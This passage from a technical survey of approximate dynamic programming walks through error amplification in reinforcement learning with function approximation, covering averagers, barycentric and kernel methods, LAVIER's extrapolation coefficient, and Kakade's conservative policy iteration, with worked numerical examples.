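where c is the part of the true Q-function that the averager cannot represent. At γ = 0.95, the multiplier on ‖c‖ is 40 if b = 0.5 and 2,000 if b = 0.01. The data distribution, which does not appear in the 1995 bound, enters here through the least frequently updated pair. It increases the multiplier in proportion to 1/b, and the bound remains polynomial in the effective horizon.

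These results assume the visiting frequencies stay constant. In Sarsa they change, because the agent's policy depends on its current estimates. Gordon analysed a version of Sarsa that follows a policy for a whole run, adds up the differences between the bootstrapped targets and the current estimates, and passes the sums through the averager. The targets use the next action that currently looks best.

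Even with state aggregation, this algorithm may never settle. In Gordon's counterexample, an agent chooses between an upper and a lower path, and the last step costs an average of 1 on the upper path and 2 on the lower one. The approximator must give both last steps the same Q-value. This shared value falls towards 1 when the upper path happens to look better, because the agent then takes it more often, and rises towards 2 when the lower path does. The shared value gives no lasting reason to prefer either path, so random variation in the costs keeps reversing the choice. Gordon simulated this with γ = 0.9, a learning rate of 0.1 and 10% exploratory actions, and plotted the oscillation over 2,000 steps. Gradually reducing the learning rate would not have stopped the oscillation.

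The oscillation is bounded, however. If the agent keeps visiting every state-action pair and the learning rates decrease suitably, the estimates approach a region around the true Q-function whose radius is proportional to ‖c‖. They converge to the true Q-function if the averager can represent it exactly, and to a single point if the agent never changes its exploration policy.

Gordon also covered problems without a discount, if every policy is certain to reach a cost-free end state. The backup is then a contraction in a weighted maximum norm, which divides the error at each state by a weight for that state. The averager must also be a non-expansion in this weighted norm, which not every averager is. Suppose the corridor robot can only move towards the dock and each step has a cost of 1. The true cost from each cell is finite, but the nearest-sample estimate rises by 1 in every round without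 limit, because the robot in the derived problem never reaches the dock.

### What averaging costs

An averager without a default value never predicts a value above its highest target or below its lowest. This prevents exaggeration but also rules out extrapolation. If the values in the three-point example continue to rise beyond position 2, the line can follow them, while nearest neighbour keeps predicting 1. An averager therefore needs samples near every state that matters to predict accurately. A poor data distribution cannot raise the amplification factor above γ, but it can make ε large. Because the bound uses the maximum norm, a single badly covered region can make the bound large for every state.

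The number of samples needed to cover the state space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Placing samples 0.1 apart along each side of a unit cube takes about 100 samples in two dimensions, a million in six and ten billion in ten. For nearest neighbour on a value function of limited steepness, ε is proportional to the spacing, so if the effective horizon doubles, the spacing must halve to keep 2ε/(1 − γ) constant. Even if the value function becomes no steeper, this takes 64 times as many samples in six dimensions, and in general the number of samples grows polynomially with the horizon, with the number of dimensions as the exponent.

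Linear features avoid this problem, so researchers kept using them despite the risk of divergence. Abbeel describes a value function for Tetris, which has about 2^200 states, with only 22 features, such as the height of each column and the number of holes. Estimating 22 weights may take relatively few boards, whereas an averager that compares whole boards needs a similar board for almost every position. An averager could compare the features instead, but it would have to cover a space of about 20 dimensions. In his thesis *Approximate Solutions to Markov Decision Processes*, Gordon (1999) looked for representations rich enough to scale well but simple enough to analyse.

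## Interpolation, kernels and limited extrapolation: Munos and Moore and their successors

Gordon's averagers keep the amplification factor at or below γ. However, his main result assumes a known model and fixed-length time steps, and an averager cannot extrapolate. Later researchers extended the idea to continuous time, built an averager from recorded transitions, and showed that a linear method can extrapolate slightly without errors growing geometrically.

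### Barycentric interpolators

A car or a robot arm moves continuously, so a program that plans its movements must divide space and time into finite pieces. In *Barycentric Interpolators for Continuous Space & Time Reinforcement Learning*, Munos and Moore (1999) studied deterministic problems of this kind, in which the state x changes under a control u according to the differential equation dx/dt = f(x, u). They asked under what conditions the computed values approach the true ones as the pieces become smaller.

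Their method stores values at grid points ξ_i, with every state within a distance δ of some grid point. Each state x lies in a small cell, such as a triangle, with grid points at its corners. Its barycentric coordinates are weights p_i(x) on those corners that are non-negative, sum to one and satisfy

x = Σ p_i(x) ξ_i.

The estimated value of x uses the same weights:

V(x) = Σ p_i(x) V(ξ_i).

A barycentric interpolator is therefore an averager whose weights must also make the weighted average of the corners' positions equal the position of x. Linear interpolation over triangles and multilinear interpolation over rectangles meet this constraint, but nearest neighbour does not, because the nearest grid point is usually not at x.

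The corridor with the charging dock shows why the constraint matters. With the nearest-sample averager, the robot in Gordon's derived problem never moves, and a finer grid does not help if the time step shrinks too. With barycentric weights, the robot moves at the correct average speed, and the randomness in its arrival time fades as the grid gets finer.

### Why the error per step must vanish faster than the step

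Let γ be the discount for one second. A backup over a time step of τ seconds then discounts by γ^τ, which is about 1 − τ ln(1/γ) for small τ. Munos and Moore keep τ proportional to δ, up to constant factors, so a finer grid means more backups per second and a contraction factor closer to one. If every backup adds an error of ε, the total levels off at

ε/(1 − γ^τ) ≈ ε/(τ ln(1/γ)).

This total shrinks to zero only if ε vanishes faster than τ. The table gives the total for γ = 0.95 and three ways ε might depend on the time step.

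| Time step τ | Effective horizon, in backups | Total if ε = 0.001 | Total if ε = 0.01τ | Total if ε = 0.1τ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 195 | 0.195 | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| 0.01 | 1,950 | 1.95 | 0.195 | 0.0195 |
| 0.001 | 19,500 | 19.5 | 0.195 | 0.00195 |

If ε is fixed, a finer time step makes the result worse. If ε is proportional to τ, refinement brings no improvement.

When the value function is smooth, the geometric constraint makes the interpolation error small enough. Copying the value of the nearest grid point causes an error proportional to δ (fourth column). Barycentric interpolation reproduces linear functions exactly, so its error comes only from the curvature of the value function and is proportional to δ² (last column). Munos and Moore's proof requires only conditions that make the value function continuous; it need not be smooth.

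### Conditions for an approximate model

A program rarely knows the dynamics exactly. In round n, Munos and Moore's update for a grid point ξ uses an estimated next state η_n, an estimated delay τ_n and an estimated reward per unit of time r_n:

V_{n+1}(ξ) = max over u of [γ^(τ_n) V_n(η_n) + τ_n r_n].

With a perfect model, the next state would be η = ξ + τ f(ξ, u). At the boundary of the state space, where the task ends, the value is an estimate of the terminal reward. Their theorem allows the following errors.

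| Estimated quantity | Permitted error |
|---|---|
| Barycentric coordinates of the next state | of order δ |
| Time delay | of order δ² |
| Reward per unit of time | of order δ |
| Terminal reward | of order δ |

The program must also keep updating every interior grid point and update every boundary point at least once. The dynamics and rewards must be bounded and Lipschitz (their values at two states differ by at most a constant times the distance between the states). The boundary must be smooth, and wherever one control moves the state along it, another must move the state strictly inwards and a third strictly outwards. Under these conditions, V_n converges uniformly to the true value function on every closed and bounded region inside the state space as n grows and δ shrinks.

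The permitted errors differ because they enter the backup differently. The update multiplies the reward rate by τ, so an error of order δ in the rate adds only order δ² to the value. An error in the delay has no such multiplier. An error in the coordinates multiplies the differences between values at neighbouring grid points, and these differences vanish as the grid becomes finer. The terminal reward enters only where the task ends, so its error does not accumulate. The largest error therefore satisfies

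new error ≤ (1 − kδ) · old error + o(δ),

where k is a positive constant and o(δ) is a quantity that vanishes faster than δ. Munos and Moore call this a weak contraction. It is the error recursion with an amplification factor of 1 − kδ, and the total levels off at o(δ)/(kδ), which tends to zero.

These conditions also determine how much data the model needs. Since a cell has a width of order δ, an error of order δ in the coordinates means an error of order δ² in the position. A nearest-neighbour model of the dynamics therefore needs observations spaced about δ² apart, while Munos and Moore note that local regression needs a spacing of only about δ. For δ = 0.1 on a unit square, ignoring constants, nearest neighbour needs 10,000 observations and local regression needs 100. In four dimensions, the numbers are 100 million and 10,000. The model may change from round to round, so a program can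 start with a coarse grid and a rough model and refine both as it learns.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it does not bound the error for any particular grid. It also covers only deterministic dynamics. Munos and Moore left both gaps to future work. As in other grid methods, the size of the grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The choice of interpolation affects only the computation needed to look up one value. In ten dimensions, multilinear interpolation combines 1,024 grid values, while linear interpolation combines 11.

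### Kernel-based reinforcement learning

Ormoneit and Sen (2002), in *Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the model with recorded transitions. To estimate the value of taking action a in state s, their algorithm finds the recorded transitions in which the agent took action a and averages their outcomes, giving more weight to those that started near s. Barreto, Precup and Pineau (2014), in *Practical Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the estimate as

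Q(s, a) = Σ κ_i(s) [r_i + γ V(s′_i)],

where transition i started in state s_i, earned reward r_i and ended in state s′_i. The weight κ_i(s) comes from a kernel, a function that decreases with the distance between s and s_i. Dividing each kernel value by the sum of all of them makes the weights sum to one. A width parameter sets how quickly the weights fall with distance.

Suppose s = 0.5 and the agent took action a from states 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. A Gaussian kernel with a width of 0.1 gives these transitions weights of about 0.35, 0.57 and 0.08. If the rewards are zero, the next states have estimated values of 2, 3 and 5, and γ = 0.95, then Q(s, a) is about 2.67.

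The kernel weights form a random averager because they depend on where the recorded transitions happened to start, and the observed next states replace an exact average over all possible next states. Once the dataset is fixed, however, the weights are fixed too. They are non-negative and sum to one, so the amplification factor is γ for every dataset, even a small or badly distributed one. Ormoneit and Sen therefore state that the algorithm converges to a unique solution whatever its starting values. That solution still depends on which transitions were sampled.

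The counterpart of Gordon's derived problem here has the recorded next states as its states, and taking action a in s leads to s′_i with probability κ_i(s). Ormoneit and Glynn, in *Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning in Average-Cost Problems*, used the same interpretation to prove convergence when the aim is to minimise the average cost per step, without a discount. They point out that earlier work on local averaging, including Gordon's thesis, assumed known transition probabilities, whereas their method needs only a recorded run.

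Ormoneit and Sen also proved that the method is consistent. As Barreto and colleagues state the result, the probability of choosing a suboptimal action converges to zero if the number of transitions for every action grows without limit and the kernel width shrinks at an "admissible" rate. If the width does not shrink, the average keeps including transitions from states that differ from s, but if it shrinks too fast, each average contains too few transitions and remains noisy.

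### Smoothness and its cost

Local averaging works only if an action has similar outcomes in nearby states. A later paper with the same main title, *Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), states one such condition precisely. The reward and the distribution of next states must both be Lipschitz, with constants λ_r and λ_p respectively. The distance between two distributions is the 1-Wasserstein distance, the least average distance probability must move to turn one into the other. The optimal Q-function at every step is then Lipschitz as well.

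The Lipschitz constant of Q can still depend strongly on the horizon. Let L_h be the steepness of Q at step h, meaning the most by which it can change per unit of distance. Nearby states differ in reward by at most λ_r per unit of distance, and their next states are at most λ_p times as far apart, so

L_h ≤ λ_r + λ_p L_{h+1}.

This has the same form as the error recursion, with λ_p in place of the amplification factor. For λ_r = 1 and H = 20, the bound on the steepness at the first step is about 9 if λ_p = 0.9, 20 if λ_p = 1 and 187 if λ_p = 1.2. An averager's own error is proportional to the steepness of the function it averages. If the dynamics drive nearby states apart, an averager can therefore need sample spacing that shrinks geometrically with the horizon, even though its amplification factor never exceeds one. In six dimensions, a steepness of 187 instead of 20 requires about 660,000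 times as many samples for the same accuracy.

Ormoneit and Sen also found that value estimates in reinforcement learning are typically more biased than estimates in a comparable regression problem. Bootstrapping is one reason to expect this, because the bias from smoothing can accumulate over the steps of a plan.

The derived problem also takes a lot of computation to solve. With n recorded transitions, it has n states, and each round of value iteration takes on the order of n² operations per action. Barreto and colleagues reduce this computation by approximating the n × n matrix of transition probabilities by a product DK, where D is n × m, K is m × n, and m is much smaller than n. If every row of D and K is non-negative and sums to one, the same is true of the m × m matrix KD. The compressed problem is then an ordinary decision problem with m states, so the amplification factor is still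 γ. For n = 100,000 and m = 100, the matrix shrinks from 10 billion entries to 10,000. Their algorithm outperformed fitted Q-iteration on several offline tasks.

Ormoneit and Glynn tested their version on a choice between stocks and a riskless asset. On German stock index data, it achieved a better risk-adjusted return than buying and holding in each year from 1996 to 1999, but a much worse one in 2000. The state was a single number, an estimate of market volatility, so the test provides little evidence about problems with many dimensions.

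### Anchor points and the extrapolation coefficient

Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2019), in *Limiting Extrapolation in Linear Approximate Value Iteration*, wanted to keep linear features while limiting the amplification that least squares can cause. Their method needs a simulator that the program can start from any state and action. Working backwards from the last step of the plan, it estimates Q at each step as follows:

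1. Choose a set of K state-action pairs, called anchor points.
2. At each anchor point, run the simulator many times and average the reward plus the highest estimated Q-value in the next state. Call the result q_i.
3. For any other pair (s, a), find coefficients θ_i that express its features as a combination of the anchor features, φ(s, a) = Σ θ_i φ(s_i, a_i). If several sets of coefficients would work, take the one with the smallest absolute sum Σ |θ_i|.
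4. Predict Q(s, a) = Σ θ_i q_i.

The coefficients may be negative, so the method can extrapolate. If the true Q-function is linear in the features and the anchor values are exact, step 4 reproduces the function exactly, because the coefficients that combine the features also combine the values.

Let L be the largest value of Σ |θ_i| over all state-action pairs. Zanette and colleagues call it the extrapolation coefficient or the amplification factor. If no anchor value is wrong by more than e, then no prediction is wrong by more than

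|Σ θ_i e_i| ≤ Σ |θ_i| · e ≤ L · e,

apart from the error of the linear model itself. For an averager, L is at most one, and the inequality is the step that makes it a non-expansion.

The choice of anchor points can change L greatly without changing the class of functions. Suppose the functions are straight lines over positions from 0 to 2. With anchors at 0 and 2, the prediction at every position is a weighted average of the two anchor values, so L = 1. With anchors at 0 and 1, the prediction at position 2 is twice the value at 1 minus the value at 0, so L = 3. Over 20 steps, the permitted growth factor is 1 in the first case and about 3.5 billion in the second.

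More generally, L is at most one if every feature vector lies in the convex hull of the anchor features, which is the set of all their weighted averages. This can require many anchors. If the feature vectors fill a cube in d dimensions, the anchors must include all 2^d corners, about a million for d = 20. Zanette and colleagues therefore propose a greedy procedure that starts with one anchor and repeatedly adds the state-action pair with the largest sum of absolute weights, until L falls below a chosen target. The procedure uses only the feature map, so it needs no simulator samples, but Zanette and colleagues give no guarantee on how many anchors it will add.

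### How much extrapolation a plan can tolerate

Suppose the best linear function is within ε_app of the true Q-function at every step, and sampling adds an error of at most ε_est to each anchor value. Zanette and colleagues then prove that

e_h ≤ L · e_{h+1} + (1 + L) ε_app + L ε_est.

This is the error recursion with c = L. For a 20-step plan, the growth depends on L as follows.

| L | Growth of a single error over 20 steps | Sum of a new error of 1 at every step |
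|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 1.05 | 2.7 | 33 |
| 1.2 | 38 | 187 |
| 1.5 | 3,300 | 6,600 |

At L = 1.05, the total error after 20 steps is only about 33 times the error added at each step, compared with 20 times without amplification. This L equals 1 + 1/H for a plan of H = 20 steps. Because (1 + 1/H)^H is less than e, about 2.718, for every H, a coefficient of at most 1 + 1/H never multiplies an error by more than e over the whole plan. This limit on L falls as the plan gets longer, reaching 1.01 for 100 steps. If L stayed at 1.05 for 100 steps, an error could grow by a factor of about 130.

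The main theorem assumes that all values and rewards lie between 0 and 1. To bring the loss caused by sampling noise below α, the method needs about

K · H⁵ · L^(2H)/α²

simulated transitions, up to a logarithmic factor. The learned policy then loses at most α + 4H² · L^H · ε_app compared with the optimal policy. If L is at most 1 + 1/H, both expressions are polynomial in the horizon. The theorem does not require Bellman completeness, and it holds even if the inherent Bellman error, which measures how far a backup can carry a function out of the class, is infinite.

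Polynomial growth can still produce very large numbers. With 10 anchors, H = 20, L = 1.05 and α = 0.1, the formula gives about 23 billion transitions, excluding the logarithmic factor, and 1.6 million times as many if L = 1.5. The multiplier on ε_app is about 4,200 at L = 1.05, so the linear model must be extremely accurate for the guarantee to be useful. Zanette and colleagues conjecture that a better analysis could greatly reduce the dependence on the horizon. They point to a 2019 result by Yang and Wang with a much better dependence, but it assumes an inherent Bellman error of zero.

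### The experiments

Zanette and colleagues compared their algorithm, LAVIER, with least-squares value iteration on small problems, averaging 100 simulations for each result. They began with a variant of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state problem that has a small chance of ending the task. With equal data from both states, the error of least squares again diverged quickly. LAVIER used the two states as its anchors and remained stable because its coefficients keep L at exactly one. State 2 has twice the feature of state 1, so the coefficients for state 1 with the smallest absolute sum take half the value of state 2.

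In a chain of 50 states, the agent had to ignore a small reward at its starting point and travel to a larger one at the far end. One feature was the true Q-value itself and the other was random noise, so realizability held. Given the same number of samples, LAVIER with an extrapolation coefficient of at most 1.2 consistently found better policies than least squares. At L = 1.2, the bound allows errors to grow by a factor of about 9,100 over 50 steps, so LAVIER did much better than the theorem guarantees. In a related test, Zanette and colleagues gradually shifted the samples towards an action that the optimal policy rarely takes. Both algorithms got worse, but LAVIER declined much more slowly.

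Their most informative experiment uses a sequence of states in which the agent can choose among 100 actions, each represented by a point on the unit circle. Every action earns a random reward with mean zero and leads to the next state, so the true value is zero throughout. Before entering the sequence, the agent can take a reward of 10 instead, and it chooses correctly unless it greatly overestimates the value of the sequence. Least squares was fitted to samples of just two actions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are the most informative pair for an ordinary regression.

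The estimates grow exponentially with the number of backups. If the estimated value of the next state is v, both sampled actions have a target of v plus noise, and the fitted linear function has weights of about (v, v). At the action halfway between the two, (1/√2, 1/√2), the function predicts about √2 · v. The next backup uses this prediction because it takes the maximum over actions. Each step therefore multiplies the estimate by about 1.41, and 20 steps multiply it by about 1,024.

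Additional anchors reduce the factor. Since a negative coefficient can represent the opposite direction, anchors spread evenly over half the circle are enough.

| Anchor directions | L | Growth over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.414 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 1.155 | 18 |
| 4 | 1.082 | 4.9 |
| 6 | 1.035 | 2.0 |

Zanette and colleagues ran LAVIER with targets of 1.5, 1.2 and 1.05 for the coefficient. At 1.5, the estimates were more accurate for the first few backups but then diverged steeply. At 1.05, the estimates were noisier at first, which Zanette and colleagues attribute to higher variance, but remained much more stable as the number of steps grew. Using more anchors therefore reduces amplification but makes the estimates noisier unless more samples are collected.

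They also used least-squares temporal difference learning, which solves for the value function directly instead of iterating, to evaluate the policy that always takes the halfway action. The estimates again became worse as the sequence grew longer. Solving directly removes the divergence in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state problem, but it cannot help here because the equations themselves multiply the noise by √2 at each state.

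The evidence comes from toy problems, and two of the tests used the true Q-values as features, which are unavailable in practice. According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *Limiting Extrapolation in Linear Approximate Value Iteration* (2019), the reviewers found the idea interesting but the experiments "less satisfactory" for showing its strengths and limitations. LAVIER also depends on choosing where to sample. If a fixed dataset contains only the actions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the features of the halfway action determine both coefficients, and L cannot fall below √2.

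## Kakade's analysis of distribution mismatch

Averagers and well-chosen anchor points limit how much a fit can enlarge an error, and their guarantees concern the largest error at any state. Regression on sampled data keeps only the average error small. Kakade's doctoral thesis at University College London, *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (2003), examines what a small average error can guarantee when a new policy visits different states from those in the data.

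### Guarantees in the maximum norm

Suppose an estimate of the optimal Q-function is within ε of the truth for every state and action. The estimate for the action that a greedy policy chooses may be ε too high while the estimate for the best action is ε too low, so the choice can cost up to 2ε. The policy may repeat such a mistake at every step, which gives a total loss of at most

2ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2ε/(1 − γ).

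Comparing actions by r + γV(s′) multiplies the error in an estimate of V by γ, which gives the bound of 2γε/(1 − γ) in Abbeel's slides.

Approximate policy iteration repeatedly estimates the value function of the current policy, then switches to the greedy policy for that estimate. The policies may never converge, but if every estimate of V is within ε of the true value, their loss in the long run is at most 2γε/(1 − γ)².

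With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the two bounds are 19.8 and 1,980. No policy can have a discounted return above 100, so the policy iteration bound of 1,980 holds for every policy and is uninformative. Reducing it to 1 would require ε to be about 0.00005 at every state.

Better proofs cannot improve these bounds much, because Kakade's examples, adapted from Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, reach the corresponding limits for errors in Q. In one, an agent in state 1 can stay there for no reward or go to state 2, where it remains. Going earns 0.2, as does every later step in state 2. At γ = 0.99, going is worth 20, and staying for one step before going is worth 19.8. If the estimate for going is 0.1 too low and the estimate for staying is 0.1 too high, the two actions look equal, so the greedy policy may choose to stay. It then faces the same choice with the same errors at the next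 step, so it stays forever and loses the full 20.

The example for policy iteration is a long chain of states. State 0 leads only to itself, and in every other state i the agent can "go" to state i − 1 or "stay". The reward is 1 for going and for every step in state 0, but only 0.99^i for staying in state i. The optimal policy always goes, and its value is 100 in every state.

Suppose policy iteration starts with this optimal policy. In state 1, staying for one step is 0.01 worse than going, so errors of 0.005 can switch the policy to staying. Staying forever is worth 99. This reduces the value of going from state 2, where staying for one step is now also 0.01 worse, so the next round can switch the policy to staying there too. After 100 rounds, state 100 can be worth about 37 instead of 100. Each round needs errors at only one state, and they never exceed 0.005.

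### What regression controls

The average error can be small even when the error at one state is large. If a million states have equal weight and the root mean squared error is 0.001, the error at one of them can be as large as 1. A guarantee that bounds maximum error in terms of average error therefore gets weaker as the number of states grows. Kakade calls the maximum norm "the bane" of attempts to prove guarantees that do not depend on the size of the state space.

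Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that temporal-difference learning with linear features is stable when the data is on-policy, but such data gives little weight to states that the current policy rarely visits. Spreading the data more evenly would reduce the worst errors, but the stability proof would no longer apply.

Kakade finds the same gap in a linear programming method by de Farias and Van Roy (2001). They showed that the estimated values were accurate on average under a chosen distribution, but their guarantee for the resulting greedy policy depends on whether that policy visits states where the estimates are accurate. Kakade notes that practitioners often do better than the worst case, and he leaves open when greedy updates are safe if only the average error is small.

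### The performance difference lemma

To compare two policies without the maximum norm, Kakade uses the advantage function. The advantage of action a in state s under policy π is

A_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s).

It measures how much the agent gains by taking action a once and then returning to π. For any old policy π, new policy π′ and starting state s₀, the performance difference lemma states that

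V_π′(s₀) − V_π(s₀) = E_π′ [Σ γ^t A_π(s_t, a_t)],

where the sum runs over all steps t and the expectation is over runs of π′. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved this discounted form, and the thesis adds a version for a fixed horizon.

The proof starts with the total reward of π′, which is the expected sum of γ^t r_t. Add γ^(t+1) V_π(s_{t+1}) − γ^t V_π(s_t) to each term. Over a whole run, these additions cancel except for −V_π(s₀), so

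V_π′(s₀) − V_π(s₀) = E_π′ [Σ γ^t (r_t + γV_π(s_{t+1}) − V_π(s_t))].

Given s_t and a_t, the expected value of r_t + γV_π(s_{t+1}) is Q_π(s_t, a_t), so the expected value of the expression in the inner brackets is A_π(s_t, a_t). This proves the lemma.

The lemma is an exact equation that holds for any two policies. It uses the old policy's advantages but averages them over the states the new policy visits. An algorithm that learns from runs of the old policy estimates these advantages most accurately in the states that the old policy visits often. If the new policy visits some state 50 times as often as the old one, an error there counts 50 times as much as it did in the regression that estimated the advantages.

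The same mismatch makes it hard to tell whether a policy π is already good. The lemma shows that π is close to optimal only if its advantages are small in the states that an optimal policy visits. If they are small only in the states that π visits, π may look close to optimal when it is not.

### The combination lock

A small problem, often called a combination lock, makes the mismatch easy to calculate. The agent starts in the first cell of a row and must reach the last cell in exactly H steps to earn a reward of 1. Of the three actions in each cell, one moves the agent forward and two move it back, so the agent can no longer earn the reward after a single wrong action.

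Suppose the old policy chooses actions at random and the new policy always moves forward. For H = 3, the lemma gives the following figures, where "on track" means that the agent has made no mistake yet.

| Step | Chance that the random policy is on track | Advantage of moving forward | Advantage × random policy's visits | Advantage × optimal policy's visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2/27 | 2/27 | 2/27 |
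| 2 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 2/27 | 2/9 |
| 3 | 1/9 | 2/3 | 2/27 | 2/3 |
| Total | | | 0.22 | 0.96 |

The optimal policy earns 1 and the random policy earns 1/27, so the true difference is 26/27, or about 0.96. Weighting the advantages by the optimal policy's visits gives exactly this difference, while weighting them by the random policy's visits gives less than a quarter of it.

The gap widens rapidly as the plan gets longer. For H = 20, the total under the random policy's visits is 40/3^20, about one part in 87 million, but the true difference is almost exactly 1. The optimal policy always reaches the last cell and the random policy reaches it with probability 1/3^20, so the optimal policy visits that cell 3^H times as often, or about 3.5 billion times.

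Kakade and Langford illustrate the problem with a chain of 50 states and no time limit, where random play takes about 10^15 steps on average to reach the goal. Until then, a policy gradient method, which adjusts the policy in the direction that most increases its reward, has no data from which to estimate that direction. The true gradient is close to zero because it weights the advantages in each state by how often the current policy visits that state, so the gradient can be small even when the policy is poor.

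Learning can also be slow without a long chain of states. In another of their examples, an agent moves between two states and earns the most by staying in the second. It initially spends 80% of its time in the first state, where staying earns a smaller reward. Gradient ascent therefore reinforces staying in the first state, which reduces visits to the second and slows learning there. The share of time spent in the second state falls from 20% to about one in ten million, and the average reward hardly improves for a very long time.

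### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration changes both the states on which the agent learns and the size of each policy update. It requires a restart distribution μ, from which the agent can draw a new starting state at any time. This is a weaker requirement than a simulator that can start from any chosen state, but it rules out learning from a single unbroken run or a fixed dataset.

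The algorithm also needs a procedure that proposes a new policy π′. Let G be the average advantage of the proposed policy's actions over the current policy π, with states weighted by how often π visits them after a restart from μ. A proposal is acceptable if its G is within ε of the largest possible. With R as the largest reward, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Obtain an acceptable proposal π′ for the current policy π.
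2. Run π from restarts, try random actions in some of the states it visits, and use the returns to estimate G to within ε/3.
3. If the estimate is below 2ε/3, stop and return π.
4. Otherwise, form a new policy that follows π′ with probability α and π with probability 1 − α at every step. Set α = (1 − γ)(Ĝ − ε/3)/(4R), where Ĝ is the estimate of G, and return to step 1.

Kakade and Langford multiply all values by 1 − γ so that they lie between 0 and R. On this scale, if G = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and R = 1, α is at most about 0.00025 before the correction for estimation error. The new policy therefore replaces at most about one decision in 4,000.

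Small updates keep the new policy in states where the algorithm has measured the advantages. The mixed policy takes no action from π′ before step t with probability (1 − α)^t, and in that case it reaches the same states as π. An unexpected loss requires at least two actions from π′: one that takes the agent away from the usual states, and another taken after that. The expected gain is proportional to α, while the possible loss is roughly proportional to α² for small α. Kakade and Langford prove that the improvement is at least

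(α/(1 − γ)) · [G − 2αγm/(1 − γ(1 − α))],

where m is the largest average advantage of π′ in any state, ignoring its sign. At α = 1, the algorithm switches completely to π′, and the penalty becomes 2γm/(1 − γ), the same form as in the maximum-norm bound. *Safe Policy Iteration* gives a more general reason for small updates: one policy's Q-function predicts another's performance well if both visit similar states.

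### The guarantee and the mismatch ratio

With high probability, every update improves performance from the restart distribution by at least ε²/(72R). Since performance cannot exceed R, the algorithm stops after at most 72R²/ε² proposals, which is 7,200 for R = 1 and ε = 0.1. When it stops, every policy has a G below 2ε.

The lemma converts this into a guarantee for the starting states that matter. Let d*(s) be the optimal policy's discounted share of time in state s when it starts from those states, and let d(s) be the corresponding share for the final policy π after a restart from μ. The final policy then loses at most

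(2ε/(1 − γ)) · max d*(s)/d(s) ≤ (2ε/(1 − γ)²) · max d*(s)/μ(s)

compared with the optimal policy. The second expression follows because every run starts with a draw from μ, so d(s) is at least (1 − γ)μ(s).

The ratio d*/μ measures the mismatch between the optimal policy's state visits and the restart distribution. It involves only the optimal policy, whereas the concentrability coefficients in Munos and Szepesvári's bounds for fitted value iteration cover other policies too. If the agent in a combination lock always starts in the first cell and initially acts at random, the ratio d*/d at the last cell is 3^H. If it instead restarts evenly across the n cells, d*/μ is at most n in every cell. For H = 20, restarting evenly reduces the ratio from about 3.5 billion to at most 21.

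The mismatch ratio multiplies the final error once, whereas the amplification factor c in the error recursion multiplies the error at every step. The lecture notes *Approximate Dynamic Programming* point out that conservative policy iteration doesn't need to bootstrap, because it can evaluate policies with rollouts. The procedure that proposes policies can still use regression to fit the advantages. An average error of at most ε/2 is enough, if the average is over the states π visits and uses the largest error among the actions in each state.

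The guarantee does not depend explicitly on the number of states, but achieving a small loss can still take a very large number of proposals. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and a mismatch ratio of 21, limiting the loss to 0.1 through the second expression requires an ε of about 0.00000024, and the algorithm might then need about 1.3 quadrillion proposals. A uniform restart distribution also gives a ratio of up to n, which brings back the dependence on the number of states. Kakade and Langford therefore suggest choosing the restart distribution using prior knowledge of which states an optimal policy tends to visit. For a robot, Kakade notes in his thesis, these might be the states along the path it ought to follow.

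In *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes*, Scherrer (2014) considers the prescribed step size α too cautious for practical use and recommends searching for a good value or fixing α at a small one. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), conservative policy iteration still had no version with function approximation, such as neural networks, that preserved the guarantee of improvement at every step.

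### A separate rule for each step

Kakade's thesis gives another way to avoid the maximum norm, which is to use a non-stationary policy with a separate decision rule for each step of a fixed horizon. The algorithm chooses these rules from the last step back to the first. At step h, it estimates the value of each action, assuming that the agent will follow the rules already chosen for the later steps. It makes the rule at step h greedy with respect to these estimates and never changes it.

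The order matters because the Q-values at step h depend only on the rules for later steps, which are already final, so the algorithm estimates the advantages of the policy it will return. In a stationary policy, changing the action in one state changes it at every step, which alters the Q-values that justified the change. This effect turns a mistake of 0.2 into a loss of 20 in the two-state example.

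If e_h(s) is the largest error in the estimated Q-values at state s and step h, no action there can have an advantage of more than 2e_h(s) over the chosen one. The lemma then bounds the loss compared with any other policy π′ by

2 · Σ E_π′ [e_h(s_h)].

This bound is 2H times the average error in the states that π′ visits. For H = 100 and an average error of 0.1, it is 20. For an effective horizon of 100 and ε = 0.1, the maximum-norm bound for stationary policy iteration with errors in Q is 2,000. A non-stationary policy therefore removes one factor of the horizon from the bound and replaces the maximum error with an average.

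The average is still over the states π′ visits, which are usually unknown when π′ is the optimal policy. Kakade describes this as supervised learning with an unknown test distribution. He also developed a version that directly searches a chosen class of decision rules, using restarts from a separate distribution for each step. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in the horizon, whereas an earlier method by Kearns, Mansour and Ng builds trees of every possible action sequence. With two actions and 50 steps, one such tree has about 10^15 branches.

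Using the smaller sample adds a penalty to the guarantee when the restart distribution differs from the distribution of states visited by the comparison policy. With values between 0 and 1, the penalty is H times the total absolute difference between the two distributions, so for H = 20 the guarantee is informative only if that difference is below 0.05. Kakade acknowledges that the bound can be very loose and expected better results in practice.

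In 2003, Bagnell and colleagues proposed a similar method called Policy Search by Dynamic Programming. Scherrer adapted it to discounted problems and compared it with the other two algorithms. The table gives his bounds without constant factors, and the number of rounds when γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01.

| Algorithm | Multiplier on ε | Whose visits the data must cover | Rounds | Policies stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
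| Approximate policy iteration | 1/(1 − γ)² | Any sequence of policies | 460 | 1 |
| Conservative policy iteration | 1/(1 − γ)² | The optimal policy | 9,900 | One per round |
| Policy Search by Dynamic Programming | 1/(1 − γ) | The optimal policy | 460 | One per round |

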